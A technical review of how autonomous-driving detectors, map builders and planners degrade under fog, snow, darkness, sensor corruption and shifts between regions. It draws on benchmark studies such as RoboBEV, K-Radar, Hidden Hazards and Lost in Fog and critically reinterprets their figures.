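The best evidence that a network has misread its data is a second network that succeeds on the same data. Xie and colleagues darkened images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and tested 3D object detectors on them. The score, out of 100, combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them. BEVerse scored 46.7 on the original images, ahead of DETR3D at 42.2, but fell to 5.9 on the darkened ones, where DETR3D still scored 27.9. The darkened images evidently still contained much of the information that BEVerse missed.

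Image size may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. This version of BEVerse shrinks images to 704 by 256 pixels, while DETR3D uses 1600 by 900. Even a larger version of BEVerse, working at 1408 by 512, kept only 23% of its clean score, compared with 66% for DETR3D.

Proving that information is lost is harder, because a better network might still recover it. The clearest cases are physical. In *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, Hao, Wei and colleagues tested 31 networks that map lane lines, crossings and road edges as the car drives. Simulated snow did the most damage of any camera corruption, which they attribute to snow covering the road. A camera cannot see paint through snow, however much its network is trained.

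The car may still be able to find the lane using snowbanks or earlier frames. Winter lidar recordings in *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) show snowbanks on both sides of the road, from which a system could estimate the road's width and, if it knew the number of lanes, their rough positions. When Hao and colleagues had one map builder combine successive frames, it kept 56% of its clean score under corruption, up from 47%, and the clean score also improved.

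Yang and Bos cite earlier work on matched clear and snowy recordings, which found that real snow causes two types of uncertainty, one that more data can reduce and one that it can't.

### Losses on artificially degraded data

RoboBEV, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, tests 33 models with eight types of corruption, each at three strengths. Detectors that did better on clean images generally did better on degraded ones too, which is consistent with the second premise, but there were large exceptions. The scores below combine each detector's published clean score with the share of it that the detector kept under corruption.

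| Detector | Clean | Average of eight corruptions | Fog | Dark | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 27.9 | 19.1 |
| Sparse4D | 54.4 | 29.9 | 38.8 | 25.1 | 22.6 |
| SOLOFusion | 53.8 | 34.7 | 44.8 | 26.3 | 13.8 |

Sparse4D's 12-point lead over DETR3D almost disappears in the average. SOLOFusion, with nearly the same clean score as Sparse4D, keeps about 42% of its lead over DETR3D. Each of the three detectors also comes first in one of the last three columns, so a single robustness score would be a poor guide for a developer who knows which weather to expect.

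Robo3D does the same for lidar, with 34 models and eight corruptions. Some of the newest networks for labelling lidar points beat an older baseline on clean data but made larger errors than it did under corruption. In simulated fog, the error of one network, GFNet, was 31% higher than the baseline's on one dataset and 34% lower on another. Kong and colleagues attribute such differences to the lidar and how it collected the data, so a fog result may not carry over when a manufacturer changes the sensor.

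All of these corruptions are artificial and may not match real weather closely. The results also depend on how strong the corruptions are. DETR3D lost only 7% of its score in RoboBEV's fog, but that figure is hard to interpret because the fog is defined by the thickness and smoothness of a software effect rather than by visibility in metres.

### Depth in a weather chamber

Walz and colleagues avoided that problem by making real fog and rain in a 200-metre hall in Japan. They placed cars, mannequins and lost cargo at various distances, and scanned these scenes with a surveying laser to get the true depths. They then tested eight methods of estimating depth in fog with visibilities from 20 to 200 metres and in rain of 30 to 80 millimetres an hour. The average daytime errors for five of them, in metres, were:

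| Method | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated cameras plus light-sensitive colour cameras | 1.68 | 3.20 | 14.08 |
| Pair of gated cameras | 2.42 | 3.40 | 5.41 |
| Lidar plus colour camera | 2.75 | 11.27 | 36.05 |
| Pair of colour cameras | 5.11 | 8.29 | 16.02 |
| Single colour camera | 13.08 | 22.15 | 21.66 |

A method's rank in clear air is a poor guide to its rank in fog. Across all eight methods, the two daytime rankings correlate at only 0.19. Lidar with a colour camera is nearly twice as accurate as a pair of colour cameras in clear air, but less than half as accurate in fog. The lidar method did poorly in fog even though its training data included fog. Walz and colleagues attribute this to false returns, which the method couldn't distinguish from real objects.

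A gated camera sends out a flash and opens its shutter after a short delay. Light from an object 60 metres away takes about 400 billionths of a second to return, so a shutter that stays closed until just before then blocks the earlier glow from nearby droplets. The camera therefore records contrast that an ordinary one would lose. Adding colour cameras to the gated camera improved accuracy in clear air but more than doubled the error in fog, mainly because their images were so poor when visibility fell below 40 metres.

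### When bad weather raises the score

Yang and Bos tested five lidar detectors on recordings of real snowy drives in Michigan and Canada, and accuracy rose as the snow got heavier. The falling flakes did harm detection, since removing them from the Michigan data with software improved average precision, a standard detection score, by 6.72%. But the cars in heavier snow also returned more laser points, and the number of points affected detection far more than the amount of snowfall did.

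Snow may make a car easier for lidar to detect by making it slightly bigger and giving it a matt surface. Smooth paint can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor, while snow scatters it in all directions, including back. A separate controlled study of snow-covered cars supports this explanation. The finding applies only to cars, and a pedestrian in falling snow may well get harder to detect.

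*RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) reports that a lidar–radar detector called L4DR scored 89.7 in fog and 76.8 in normal weather on K-Radar, a set of real recordings in seven kinds of weather. Fog is unlikely to have improved detection. The foggy recordings came from different drives, perhaps with easier traffic, and without a paired test nobody can separate the effect of the weather from that of the scene. Anyone who cites a high score in fog as evidence of safety should also show the score for the same scenes in clear air.

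### Why a second sensor doesn't always help

Fog, darkness and rain harm different sensors, so combining sensors often helps. A camera–radar detector that Park and colleagues tested scored 41.5 across all weather in the K-Radar dataset, and adding lidar raised this to 66.4. Cars that rely on cameras alone, as Tesla's do, have no other type of sensor to compensate when the cameras degrade.

The gain depends on how the network uses each sensor. Xie et al. and Hao et al. tested models trained with both cameras and lidar after either blacking out every camera image or removing most of the lidar data. The table gives average precision out of 100. The first two models detect objects and the other two build maps, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

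| Model | Both sensors | Cameras blacked out | Lidar mostly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 62.5 | 7.9 |
| TransFusion | 64.5 | 57.6 | 3.4 |
| MapTR | 62.5 | 22.5 | 20.4 |
| HIMap | 74.3 | 5.4 | 32.8 |

BEVFusion and TransFusion depend almost completely on lidar. Lidar gives exact distances, so it can supply most of what the network needs during training, and training then puts little pressure on the network to learn to work from cameras alone. In the last column, BEVFusion scored 7.9 with undamaged camera images and some lidar. A version trained only on cameras scores 35.6 from the same kind of images, so the fused model's low score comes from how it learnt to interpret its inputs.

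HIMap beats MapTR by nearly 12 points when both sensors work, but its score collapses without cameras. It also scores lower than MapTR in all six tests that degraded both sensors at once. A buyer who chose HIMap for its clean score would therefore have the worse map builder when slush covers the cameras.

Network design explains some of this. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied ten corruptions to five camera–lidar detectors, including fog that affected both sensors, with visibility down to 50 metres. In fog, CMT kept 81% of its score and DeepInteraction kept 58%. DeepInteraction mixes camera and lidar data early, so damage to one spreads to the other. CMT keeps them more separate, and its developers randomly removed one of them during training. TransFusion starts its search for objects from the lidar points alone, so it is especially sensitive to missing lidar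 data.

Adding a degraded sensor can also make detection worse than leaving it out. With artificially darkened images, BEVFusion's overall detection score was 67.9, compared with 69.3 for a lidar-only version. Park and colleagues found larger losses in real weather. On K-Radar drives where snow, rain or fog had completely hidden the camera's view, adding the camera lowered the scores of two lidar–radar detectors, L4DR from 59.0 to 55.6 and 3D-LRF from 38.8 to 25.4. Adding the camera had improved both detectors in clear weather.

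Park and colleagues addressed this by estimating which parts of each image to trust. They labelled training images as clear, partly covered or fully covered, then trained a small network to rate each area by how well the camera's features matched those from lidar and radar. The detector gives less weight to areas that match poorly. With this change, L4DR scored 59.0 on the hidden views and 3D-LRF scored 38.4, so the useless camera did almost no harm, and both kept a gain in clear weather. L4DR's overall score fell when it learned the weights without the labels.

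This shows that much of the harm from a bad sensor is avoidable, at least in familiar weather. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) cautions that many evaluations of lidar–radar fusion train and test on the same types of weather. A network that has learnt to ignore snow on the lens may still rely on data from a lens covered in road salt.

### Rain, fog and snow in 2026

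In ROADVIEW (2026), a project that Aksoy coordinates, fifteen partners in seven European countries worked for four years on driving in bad weather. They tested their systems on winter roads and in a hall that can produce 120 millimetres of rain an hour and fog with a visibility of about 7 metres, and presented their results in August 2026.

One of the main results is that filtering false returns out of lidar data improved the labelling of lidar points by about 5% and object detection by up to 2%. These gains are useful but small, probably because a filter can delete a point that came from a snowflake but can't recover the echo that the snowflake blocked.

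Aksoy describes ROADVIEW as progress from driving mainly in fair weather "toward reliable performance" in rain, fog and snow. That description is reasonable, since the published gains concern perception and don't include a crash rate. The project has also released Snowy Scenes, a set of more than 22,000 matched sensor recordings from Finland. According to Aksoy's slides, the recordings cover 14.4 kilometres, so they provide many views of snow from a short stretch of driving. The project's vehicles estimate visibility and slipperiness as they drive, and make a safe stop if either goes beyond the limits of their operational design domain.

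## How a degraded view changes the plan, and whether the system notices

Gains in perception, such as ROADVIEW's, make a car safer only if they lead it to take a better path. A detection can be late, flicker or never arrive, and the effect on safety depends on how the planner responds.

### From a late detection to a wrong path

Vassilev and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign. In clear air and on a dry road, the car needed about 25.6 metres to stop. They averaged the confidence of five detection networks and counted the sign as found once the average reached 0.75, which happened only 13.55 metres from the sign. A car at this speed covers 13.4 metres during a one-second reaction, so it would reach the sign at full speed, just as the brakes came on. A test that measured only whether the networks found the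 sign would record a success.

Heavy rain at night also made the average confidence fluctuate. It climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later, and passed 0.75 at about 12.5 metres. A planner that brakes whenever confidence exceeds 0.6 would brake, release the brakes and then brake again.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied the effects of such errors on a real Volkswagen. They applied 72 corruptions to recordings and then, where the software was fast enough, to live sensor data as the car drove itself along a short street at 20 kilometres per hour. Randomly thinning the lidar points removed about a quarter of the detections, yet the car finished the route at every strength. Adding one type of noise to the points on surrounding objects removed only 3% of detections, but the runs ended in a collision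 at every strength. In some runs, vehicles vanished from the detections for a few frames, and Lambertenghi and colleagues think even such brief gaps can cause a collision. Repeated gaps may also have kept the planner from settling on a stable path, which they think helps explain why the car sometimes steered too little in a bend or left the road.

They also tested a camera model that steers directly from images. Its steering error on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with its failures on the road, but none of the five worst cases on the recordings were among the five worst on the road. They tested only one car on one street, so the failure rates themselves may not apply elsewhere.

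### Where the damage falls

Detection scores usually give a parked car across the street the same weight as one in the lane ahead, although only the second should change the plan. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) tested this difference with paired images. Guo and Song chose 691 moments from the nuScenes recordings in which a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian was in the car's path, then added simulated dirt or glare to the front camera's image. The dirt or glare either covered this hazard or sat at the same height near the side of the image.

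Three vision-language-action models then planned a path from the images. A plan counted as a collision if it overlapped the hazard's recorded position at the same moment. The table shows how the collision rate (in percentage points) and the planned distance changed from the clean run.

| Model | Clean collision rate | Dirt over hazard | Dirt elsewhere | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 16.1% | +4.8, +0.64 m | +0.7, −0.03 m | +4.1, +0.07 m |
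| Qwen-Drive | 2.4% | +0.6, −1.10 m | −0.1, +0.02 m | +8.7, +0.23 m |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0% | 0, +0.62 m | 0, +0.42 m | 0, +0.63 m |

Dirt over the hazard made AutoVLA collide more often, while the same dirt elsewhere had little effect. A second run on the clean images changed the collision rate by only 0.1 points, so randomness in the model's output can't explain the rise. In 92% of the new collisions, AutoVLA planned to travel farther than it had with the clean images. With the hazard hidden, it tended to keep its speed or pull away, whereas Qwen-Drive slowed down.

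In these collisions, a planned path overlaps an object in a recording, and many would probably be mild. About 60% of AutoVLA's extra collisions under dirt started with the car standing still, as calculated from the published breakdown. The model plans five seconds ahead, and dirt raised the collision rate within the first three seconds by only 0.4 points, which is not statistically significant. A real car would replan several times in those three seconds and might detect the hazard in time.

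Two results also fit the main finding poorly. Moderate glare away from the hazard raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 2.8 points, perhaps because the simulated glare also puts a faint veil over the rest of the image. The large effect of fog on Qwen-Drive disappeared in a second set of 599 scenes that Guo and Song had kept for a final test. In those scenes, the model's collision rate was 5.2% with or without fog.

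The models did better when the view had only just degraded. Strong glare over the hazard raised AutoVLA's collision rate to 20.9% when it affected all four input frames, but only to 16.6% when it affected just the latest frame and the earlier ones still showed the hazard. A model may therefore cope better at first if it drives into glare than if it starts out in it.

Guo and Song used this in a training-free repair called temporal reference fill. The software keeps the last clean frame from each camera and compares each new frame with it, block by block. It flags blocks that have newly turned white or lost more than 65% of their texture. If the flagged blocks cover a quarter of the image or less, the software patches them from the old frame. Otherwise, the planner receives the whole old frame.

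With dirt over the hazard, the repair cut AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0%, close to its clean level. A second version, which removes haze when the whole view loses contrast, also cut collision rates on the 599 reserved scenes, from 25.6% to 21.5% for AutoVLA and from 13.4% to 7.3% for Qwen-Drive.

The test favoured the repair, though, because the cars were moving slowly. The old frame was about two seconds old, and the median speed in the original scenes was only 1.9 metres per second, so a typical car had moved about 4 metres since the camera took it. At 30 miles per hour it would have moved 27 metres, and a child who had just stepped into the road wouldn't appear in the old frame. Qwen-Drive had also sensibly slowed down under dirt, and the repair returned it to its usual speed. Another option is to let the network adjust itself as it drives, although *Coordinating Perception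 and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that this made some scenarios worse.

### How small errors build up

None of the plans in *Hidden Hazards* moved a car, so no error could lead to another. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe models that score well in open-loop tests but badly in closed-loop tests.

A simple calculation shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a planner makes a mistake with a small probability ε at each of T steps, and never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at step t then spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected number of bad steps is roughly

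ε(T − 1) + ε(T − 2) + … + ε ≈ εT² / 2

An open-loop test puts the car back on the human driver's path after every step, so it would count only εT bad steps. For a 15-second drive with ten steps a second and ε = 0.001, the count is 0.15 bad steps in open loop and about 11 in closed loop. Real planners do recover from some mistakes, and a good one may recover from most.

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery without involving perception. Its five planners received object positions directly from recorded data, so fog and dirt had no effect. While each planner drove in simulation, the researchers added noise to its acceleration and steering commands, so the car never followed them exactly.

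One kind of noise is independent at every step, like a brief jolt. The other drifts, more like a crosswind, and follows

x(k + 1) = x(k) − θ·x(k)·Δt + σ·√Δt·ε(k)

Here x is the error added to the command, Δt is the step length, ε(k) is a fresh random number, and σ is the noise strength. With θ at 2 per second, each random disturbance fades over about half a second. The drifting noise settles at a typical size of about σ/2, half that of the independent noise with the same σ.

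The table gives scores out of 100 at the strongest noise setting. The last two columns come from a separate test without noise, in four German cities and San Francisco. None of the planners had trained on these recordings.

| Planner | Clean | Independent noise | Drifting noise | New cities | Runs without at-fault collision, new cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 89.3% |
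| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 89.0% |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 89.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 78.9% |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 86.0% |

Drifting noise harmed every planner more, even though it is weaker at any one moment, because pushes in the same direction add up. Four planners scored within about four points of each other on the clean test but were 34 points apart under drifting noise. All of them had accurate object positions, so better sensors would not have closed that gap.

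CaRL learnt by trial and error in simulation, where its random actions often took it off course and it had to recover. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learnt mainly by imitating human drivers. That difference is a plausible reason for CaRL's lead under noise, but Canevaro and colleagues haven't separated its effect from those of other differences, such as CaRL's training reward, which closely matches the benchmark's score.

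CaRL's lead in the new cities is little evidence that it is safer. It scores 24.5 points more than PDM-Closed, a planner built from hand-written rules, mainly because it makes more progress along the route. The two have the same rate of at-fault collisions. In a version of the test where other cars react to the planner, CaRL is free of at-fault collisions in 84.4% of runs and PDM-Closed in 90.1%. Both figures may be too high, because the reacting cars follow simple rules, and *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) found that such traffic makes planners look better than they are.

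The scoring in the new cities is also lenient. Canevaro and colleagues let a car stray 3 metres outside the drivable area before counting a violation, ten times the usual limit. This was reasonable because the default limits cut the recorded human drivers' score from about 90 to 65. But the score would not show that a car was 2.5 metres off the road, where it could be among pedestrians.

### A small rise in mean error

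In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested how image corruption affects Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model from the chipmaker Nvidia, where they both work. The model writes a short reason for its decision and plans a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenarios with clean images and with eight corruptions: four strengths of random noise, two of fog, one of darkness and one of excess brightness.

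The mean distance between the planned and the human path rose from 2.00 metres on clean images to 2.09 metres in heavy fog and 2.30 metres under the strongest noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that these averages hide the danger. Under the mildest noise, 18.8% of plans moved more than 5 metres from the clean plan, and under the strongest noise, 70.6% did. They say a deviation that large is enough to carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed.

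The 5 metres is a total for the whole plan, not the gap at any one point. The study squares the distance between the two plans at each of the 64 points, adds the squares and takes the square root. If the plans are equally far apart at every point, a total of 5 metres means a gap of 5/√64, or about 0.6 metres. If the gap grows steadily from zero, it reaches about 1.1 metres after 6.4 seconds. Some of that gap may come from a difference in speed rather than sideways movement.

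The study's other figures confirm this. The deviation between the clean and corrupted plans averages about 10 metres over all corrupted runs. But each plan is only about 2 metres from the human path on average, so the two can be at most about 4 metres apart on average. The 10 metres must therefore be a total.

Chance may also explain some of the movement. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo turns random noise into a plan over several steps, guided by the images and the written reason. Priyadershi and Frtunikj restart the random number generator from the same point before each run, so the same image gives the same plan twice, and they conclude that chance plays no part. But if a slightly different image changes one word of the reason, every later word can change, and the plan may start from different random numbers. Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't report how often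 the plan moves 5 metres when only the random numbers change.

Other results in the study also suggest that chance matters. Two sets of runs with the same noise setting gave mean errors of 2.07 and 1.97 metres, a difference about as large as the effect of heavy fog. The study also tried six image filters, which reduced the deviation by 9.8 metres for plans that had moved more than 30 metres and increased it by 7.9 metres for plans that had moved less than 10. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the filters harm mildly degraded images. But chance alone would produce this pattern, because unusually large or small deviations are usually followed by less extreme ones.

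A changed plan isn't always worse. Darkness moved 51.7% of plans by more than 5 metres but raised the mean error by only 0.05 metres, which is not statistically significant. Many of the new plans must have been about as close to the human path as the old ones. A plan that slows down in fog would also count as a deviation, even if it were safer.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj are right that a mean can hide rare disasters. A rise of 0.30 metres could mean that every plan got slightly worse, or that 1.5% of plans got worse by 20 metres and the rest stayed the same. The second would be far more dangerous. To tell them apart, the study would need to report how many plans ended up far from the human path or hit something. The 5-metre figure only compares plans with each other.

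The strongest noise raised the error by more than the overall average at stop signals (0.36 metres) and when following another vehicle (0.34 metres). In one case, the model stopped mentioning the vehicle ahead and planned to drive on as if the lane were clear. As in *Hidden Hazards*, losing one object mattered most when the whole plan depended on it.

One gain from the clean tests did survive the corruptions. Letting the model write its reason first reduced the mean error by 0.30 metres on clean images and by an average of 0.28 metres on corrupted ones, about 92% of the clean benefit. The comparison may overstate the benefit of writing reasons, because the other runs cut the model off after a single token, a condition that may not have occurred in its training.

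### What noticing requires

A car that plans badly in fog can still be safe if it detects the problem, raises the alarm early enough and has a safe response. The alarm can stay silent in real danger (a missed alarm) or go off when nothing is wrong (a false alarm). Making it more sensitive usually reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

Lead time is the time between the alarm and the last moment the car can still act safely. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 60 metres to stop. If its monitor waits for one second of bad images, to avoid reacting to a single splash, the car needs about 80 metres. Disagreement between detectors can also come too late. In the simulation with the parked ambulance, all five networks missed the sign when the car was more than about 25 metres away. They disagreed widely only between about 25 and 10 metres, when the car no longer had room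 for a comfortable stop.

Nor can a monitor rely on a network's own confidence. Many networks give each possible label a score z and convert the scores to probabilities:

p(label) = exp(z of that label) / sum of exp(z) over all labels

If "car" scores 6 and "pedestrian" scores 1, the probability of "car" is 99.3%. If fog lowers both scores by 5, to 1 and −4, the probability is still 99.3%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so it can't show that the evidence for both labels has become weak. If the detector misses an object completely, there is no confidence score to check.

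A monitor can instead examine the image, as the degradation detection in Tesla's driver-assistance software does. This is hard to do accurately. The detector in Guo and Song's repair found 82% of the area covered by dirt and 68% of the area affected by fog, but none of the rain. It also flagged more than 2% of the image in 60% of clean frames, mostly because the scene had changed since the old frame. And it responds to dirt on any textured part of the image, although only dirt over a hazard made AutoVLA collide significantly more often.

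### Changed reasons as an alarm

Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose monitoring the reasons that Alpamayo R1 writes. Under corruption, the plan moved by an average of 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. These are totals for the whole plan, equivalent to about 0.5 and 2.7 metres at each point. Across the eight corruptions, the share of changed reasons and the size of the deviation correlate at 0.99, but mostly because stronger corruption increases both. For individual plans, the correlation is 0.53.

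They then treated any change in the reason as an alarm and any deviation above 5 metres as unsafe:

| Corruption | Unsafe plans missed | False alarms among other plans |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest noise | 21.3% | 4.1% |
| Light fog | 23.5% | 3.7% |
| Heavy fog | 40.0% | 10.2% |
| Darkness | 36.5% | 12.8% |
| Strongest noise | 36.7% | 27.1% |
| All eight | 35.3% | 10.2% |

The alarm is therefore less reliable in the conditions where it is most needed. Across all eight corruptions, 83% of alarms were correct, but about 44% of the plans in this test were unsafe. If only 1% of plans on the road were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about 6% of alarms would be correct. Even at the false-alarm rate measured in light fog, a car that checked its reasons once a second would have about 130 false alarms an hour.

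The alarm also can't run in a car in its present form, because it needs a clean copy of each corrupted image to compare the reasons given for the two. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest comparing reasons from one frame to the next, or training a small network to predict bad plans from the wording of the reasons, but they have tested neither. Speed is a smaller obstacle. Their runs took 8 to 15 seconds per plan, but *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced the model, reports 99 milliseconds.

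A harder problem is that the model bases both its reason and its plan on the same images. If fog hides a pedestrian in every frame, the model can give the same wrong reason each time, and a comparison between frames would show no change. Nor can the error be detected from the wording, since the model said the lane was clear just as firmly with corrupted images as with clean ones.

### The fallback

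Qwen-Drive slows down when dirt covers part of the view. This simple fallback kept collisions almost level in daylight, but it was not enough on real night recordings. In those recordings, Qwen-Drive planned to travel 0.51 metres less over five seconds when the dirt covered the hazard than when it lay elsewhere, which lowers its average speed by only 0.1 metres per second. Its collision rate was 9.0 points higher in the same comparison.

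A safe reduction depends on how far the car can see. With a one-second reaction and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car that can detect a pedestrian at d metres can stop in time if its speed v satisfies

v + v² / 10 ≤ d

At a detection range of 60 metres, the car's maximum safe speed is 20 metres per second, and at 30 metres it is about 13. An alarm that reports only "degraded" gives the planner no way to choose between those speeds. The planner needs an estimate of how far away the car can still detect a pedestrian and, on a slippery road, an estimate of grip as well.

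## What changes from one region to another

Developers calibrate their estimates of detection distance and grip on particular roads. The distance at which a camera can detect a person depends partly on what people wear, what they ride and what is behind them. Grip depends on how the local authority surfaces and drains the road. So either estimate may be wrong elsewhere, contrary to the fourth premise, that what holds in one region holds in another.

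| What varies | Example | Part of the system under most strain |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Dust, smog and worn vehicles in Indian cities | Perception |
| Object types and sizes | Autorickshaws, or pickups a metre longer than a European hatchback | Perception, especially size estimates |
| Road layout | Narrower lanes in Singapore than in Boston | Planner |
| Driving side | Left in Singapore and Australia, right in Germany and the United States | Planner, or the whole network in an end-to-end model |
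| Traffic rules | Turning right on red, legal in most of the United States but generally not in New York City | Planner and map |
| Local habits | Pedestrians who cross wherever they like | Prediction and planner |
| Road upkeep | Mud over the road's edge, or faded lane lines | Perception and mapping |
| Climate | Snow, monsoon rain, or the floodwater that robotaxis met in San Antonio and Atlanta | Sensors, braking and the monitor that checks the operational design domain |

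A developer can enter a turning rule or a speed limit into the car's map. Local driving habits are harder to add because nobody publishes them. For example, the system has to learn from local traffic how small a gap a motorcyclist in Hyderabad will accept, or else leave a wide margin everywhere.

A driving system may score lower in a new city because it is unfamiliar with the place, or only because the place is harder to drive in. Comparing it with a system trained locally helps distinguish these causes, although recordings from two places often also differ in weather.

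### Early tests in the United States and India

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) made that comparison with a lidar detector called PointRCNN. After training on KITTI, which was recorded in and around Karlsruhe in clear daylight, the detector scored 11.9 out of 100 for nearby cars in Waymo's recordings from Arizona and California. It scored 85.3 after training on Waymo's recordings instead.

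Much of the gap came from predicted boxes of the wrong size. Germany's best-selling car at the time, the Volkswagen Golf, was about 4 metres long, while America's, the Ford F-Series pickup, was about 5. A detection counted only if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by more than 70%. In the reverse test, on German recordings, lowering that threshold to 40% let detectors trained elsewhere do about as well as the one trained in Germany, because they had found the cars but drawn the boxes badly.

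Small errors in size are enough to fail this test. A box that is 12% too small in every dimension overlaps the true one by at most 0.88³, or 68%, and counts as a miss. Scoring from above ignores height, so the same box can overlap by up to 0.88², or 77%, and pass. This may help explain why the German detector did better on Waymo's data when scored from above (45.2).

Wang and colleagues then resized the cars in the German training scenes to match the American average and trained the detector a little further on those scenes. Its score rose to 53.3, which closed 56% of the gap. Further training on ten labelled American scenes, instead of the resized German ones, raised it to 70.9. Car size was therefore a large part of the problem but not all of it, and the lidars also differed.

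A badly drawn box is usually less dangerous than a missed car. Lidar measures the near face of a vehicle directly, but the network has to estimate how far the rest extends. A car following a pickup would still measure the distance to the tailgate roughly correctly, but its estimate of the pickup's length might be too inaccurate to tell whether it had room to pull in ahead after overtaking.

Indian roads caused losses in performance that no single correction is likely to fix. For *IDD*, Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) collected 10,004 labelled images in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. They tested a network that assigns every pixel to a category, such as road or person. The network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of European street images, and scored 76 on Cityscapes but 34 on the Indian images. A copy trained on the Indian images scored 70 on them. About 36 of the 42 lost points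 therefore came from the first network's lack of training on Indian images, and only about 6 from those images being harder.

The European network scored 30 for people, against 73 for the local one, and 30 for trucks, against 79. Its score for the road surface was higher, at 72 against 92, but it often labelled flat ground beside the road as road, even where driving on it might be unsafe. Traffic is also harder to predict. According to Varma and colleagues, motorcycles and autorickshaws are less likely to obey lanes and traffic lights, so the state of the light is a less reliable guide to what they will do next.

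The network trained on Indian images scored 49 on Cityscapes, a smaller drop than the Cityscapes-trained network had on Indian images. Training on varied traffic may prepare a network for orderly traffic better than the reverse, though the Indian dataset also had about twice as many images. *IDD-3D* (Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues, 2022) later added 12,000 labelled lidar frames from Indian roads.

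Varma and colleagues argue that such roads are a better guide to driving in much of Asia, Africa and South America. That is plausible, but a test in Hyderabad can't measure what is specific to Lagos or Lima. The newer transfer tests below mostly use Boston, Singapore and other cities with good maps and marked lanes, so they provide little evidence about the regions where the fourth premise is most doubtful.

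### Beyond the Leaderboard

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether an end-to-end model's benchmark rank predicts its behaviour near pedestrians at a new site. The researchers gave six released models, or policies, real recorded frames in three versions: the original, a copy with one pedestrian painted out, and another darkened and tinted to look like night. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all the originals, 8.5% of the painted-out copies and 89.9% of the dark ones, so the edits mostly worked.

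The main count uses 246 Singapore scenes from NAVSIM with a pedestrian near the car's path. The recorded car was usually stationary, so the researchers also ran each scene with the policy's speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second. Testing six policies on every scene at all three speeds gave 4,428 cases. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian went next, so the policy needed to react.

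A reaction counted as genuine avoidance if restoring the pedestrian moved the plan by an average of at least 0.5 metres and added at least 0.5 metres of clearance. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) qualified.

This standard is easy to meet. If a car brakes harder by a constant amount a, its position after t seconds changes by at²/2, which averages a × 2.5²/6 over the 2.5-second plan. Extra braking of about 0.5 metres per second squared would move the plan far enough, and would usually add about as much clearance when the pedestrian is straight ahead.

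However, the 1.9% does not measure how a policy performs in a new city, because five of the six policies had trained on NAVSIM or closely related recordings. Only SimLingo, which trained in the CARLA simulator, was tested on unfamiliar data. The other five mostly failed to react to pedestrians in the kind of scene they had trained on.

The table compares the policies' planned distances, their NAVSIM ranks and how often they came within 1.5 seconds of a pedestrian.

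| Policy | Planned distance ÷ human distance | NAVSIM rank, all Singapore scenes | NAVSIM rank, pedestrian nearby | Close approaches, Boston | Close approaches, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 3.2% | 13.4% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 5 | 3 | 5.4% | 15.9% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3 | 6 | 18.3% | 22.0% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 1 | 5 | 19.4% | 20.7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 2 | 1 | 25.4% | 19.5% |
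| SimLingo | 2.19 | 6 | 4 | 61.3% | 56.1% |

Yang and colleagues report that leaderboard rank did not predict how well driving policies kept clear of pedestrians in Singapore. The rank correlation was 0.43 for path error on nuScenes and 0.09 for the NAVSIM score. With only six policies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The study therefore found no good evidence that rank carries over, but it does not rule that out.

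The 0.09 doesn't have much to do with geography either, because the NAVSIM scores behind it come from 783 scenes in Singapore, the same city as the pedestrian test. AutoVLA ranks first across all 783 scenes but fifth in the 246 with a pedestrian nearby. Almost all the variation in the full-set score comes from whether a policy complies with the map, so the score is a poor measure of safety around pedestrians even within one city.

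Counting close approaches directly worked better. The six policies' rankings in Boston and Singapore correlated at 0.77, although the dataset changed along with the city. The rates were less stable, and DiffusionDrive's quadrupled. A buyer could perhaps use the Boston count to choose a policy for Singapore, but not to estimate how often it would come too close there.

### The pre-registered test

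The researchers also ran a stricter test of transfer, writing down seven predictions from 88 Boston frames before calculating any results for 148 Singapore frames. Both sets came from the same dataset, nuScenes. The test covers five policies and excludes Alpamayo 1.5 because Nvidia released it after the predictions were fixed.

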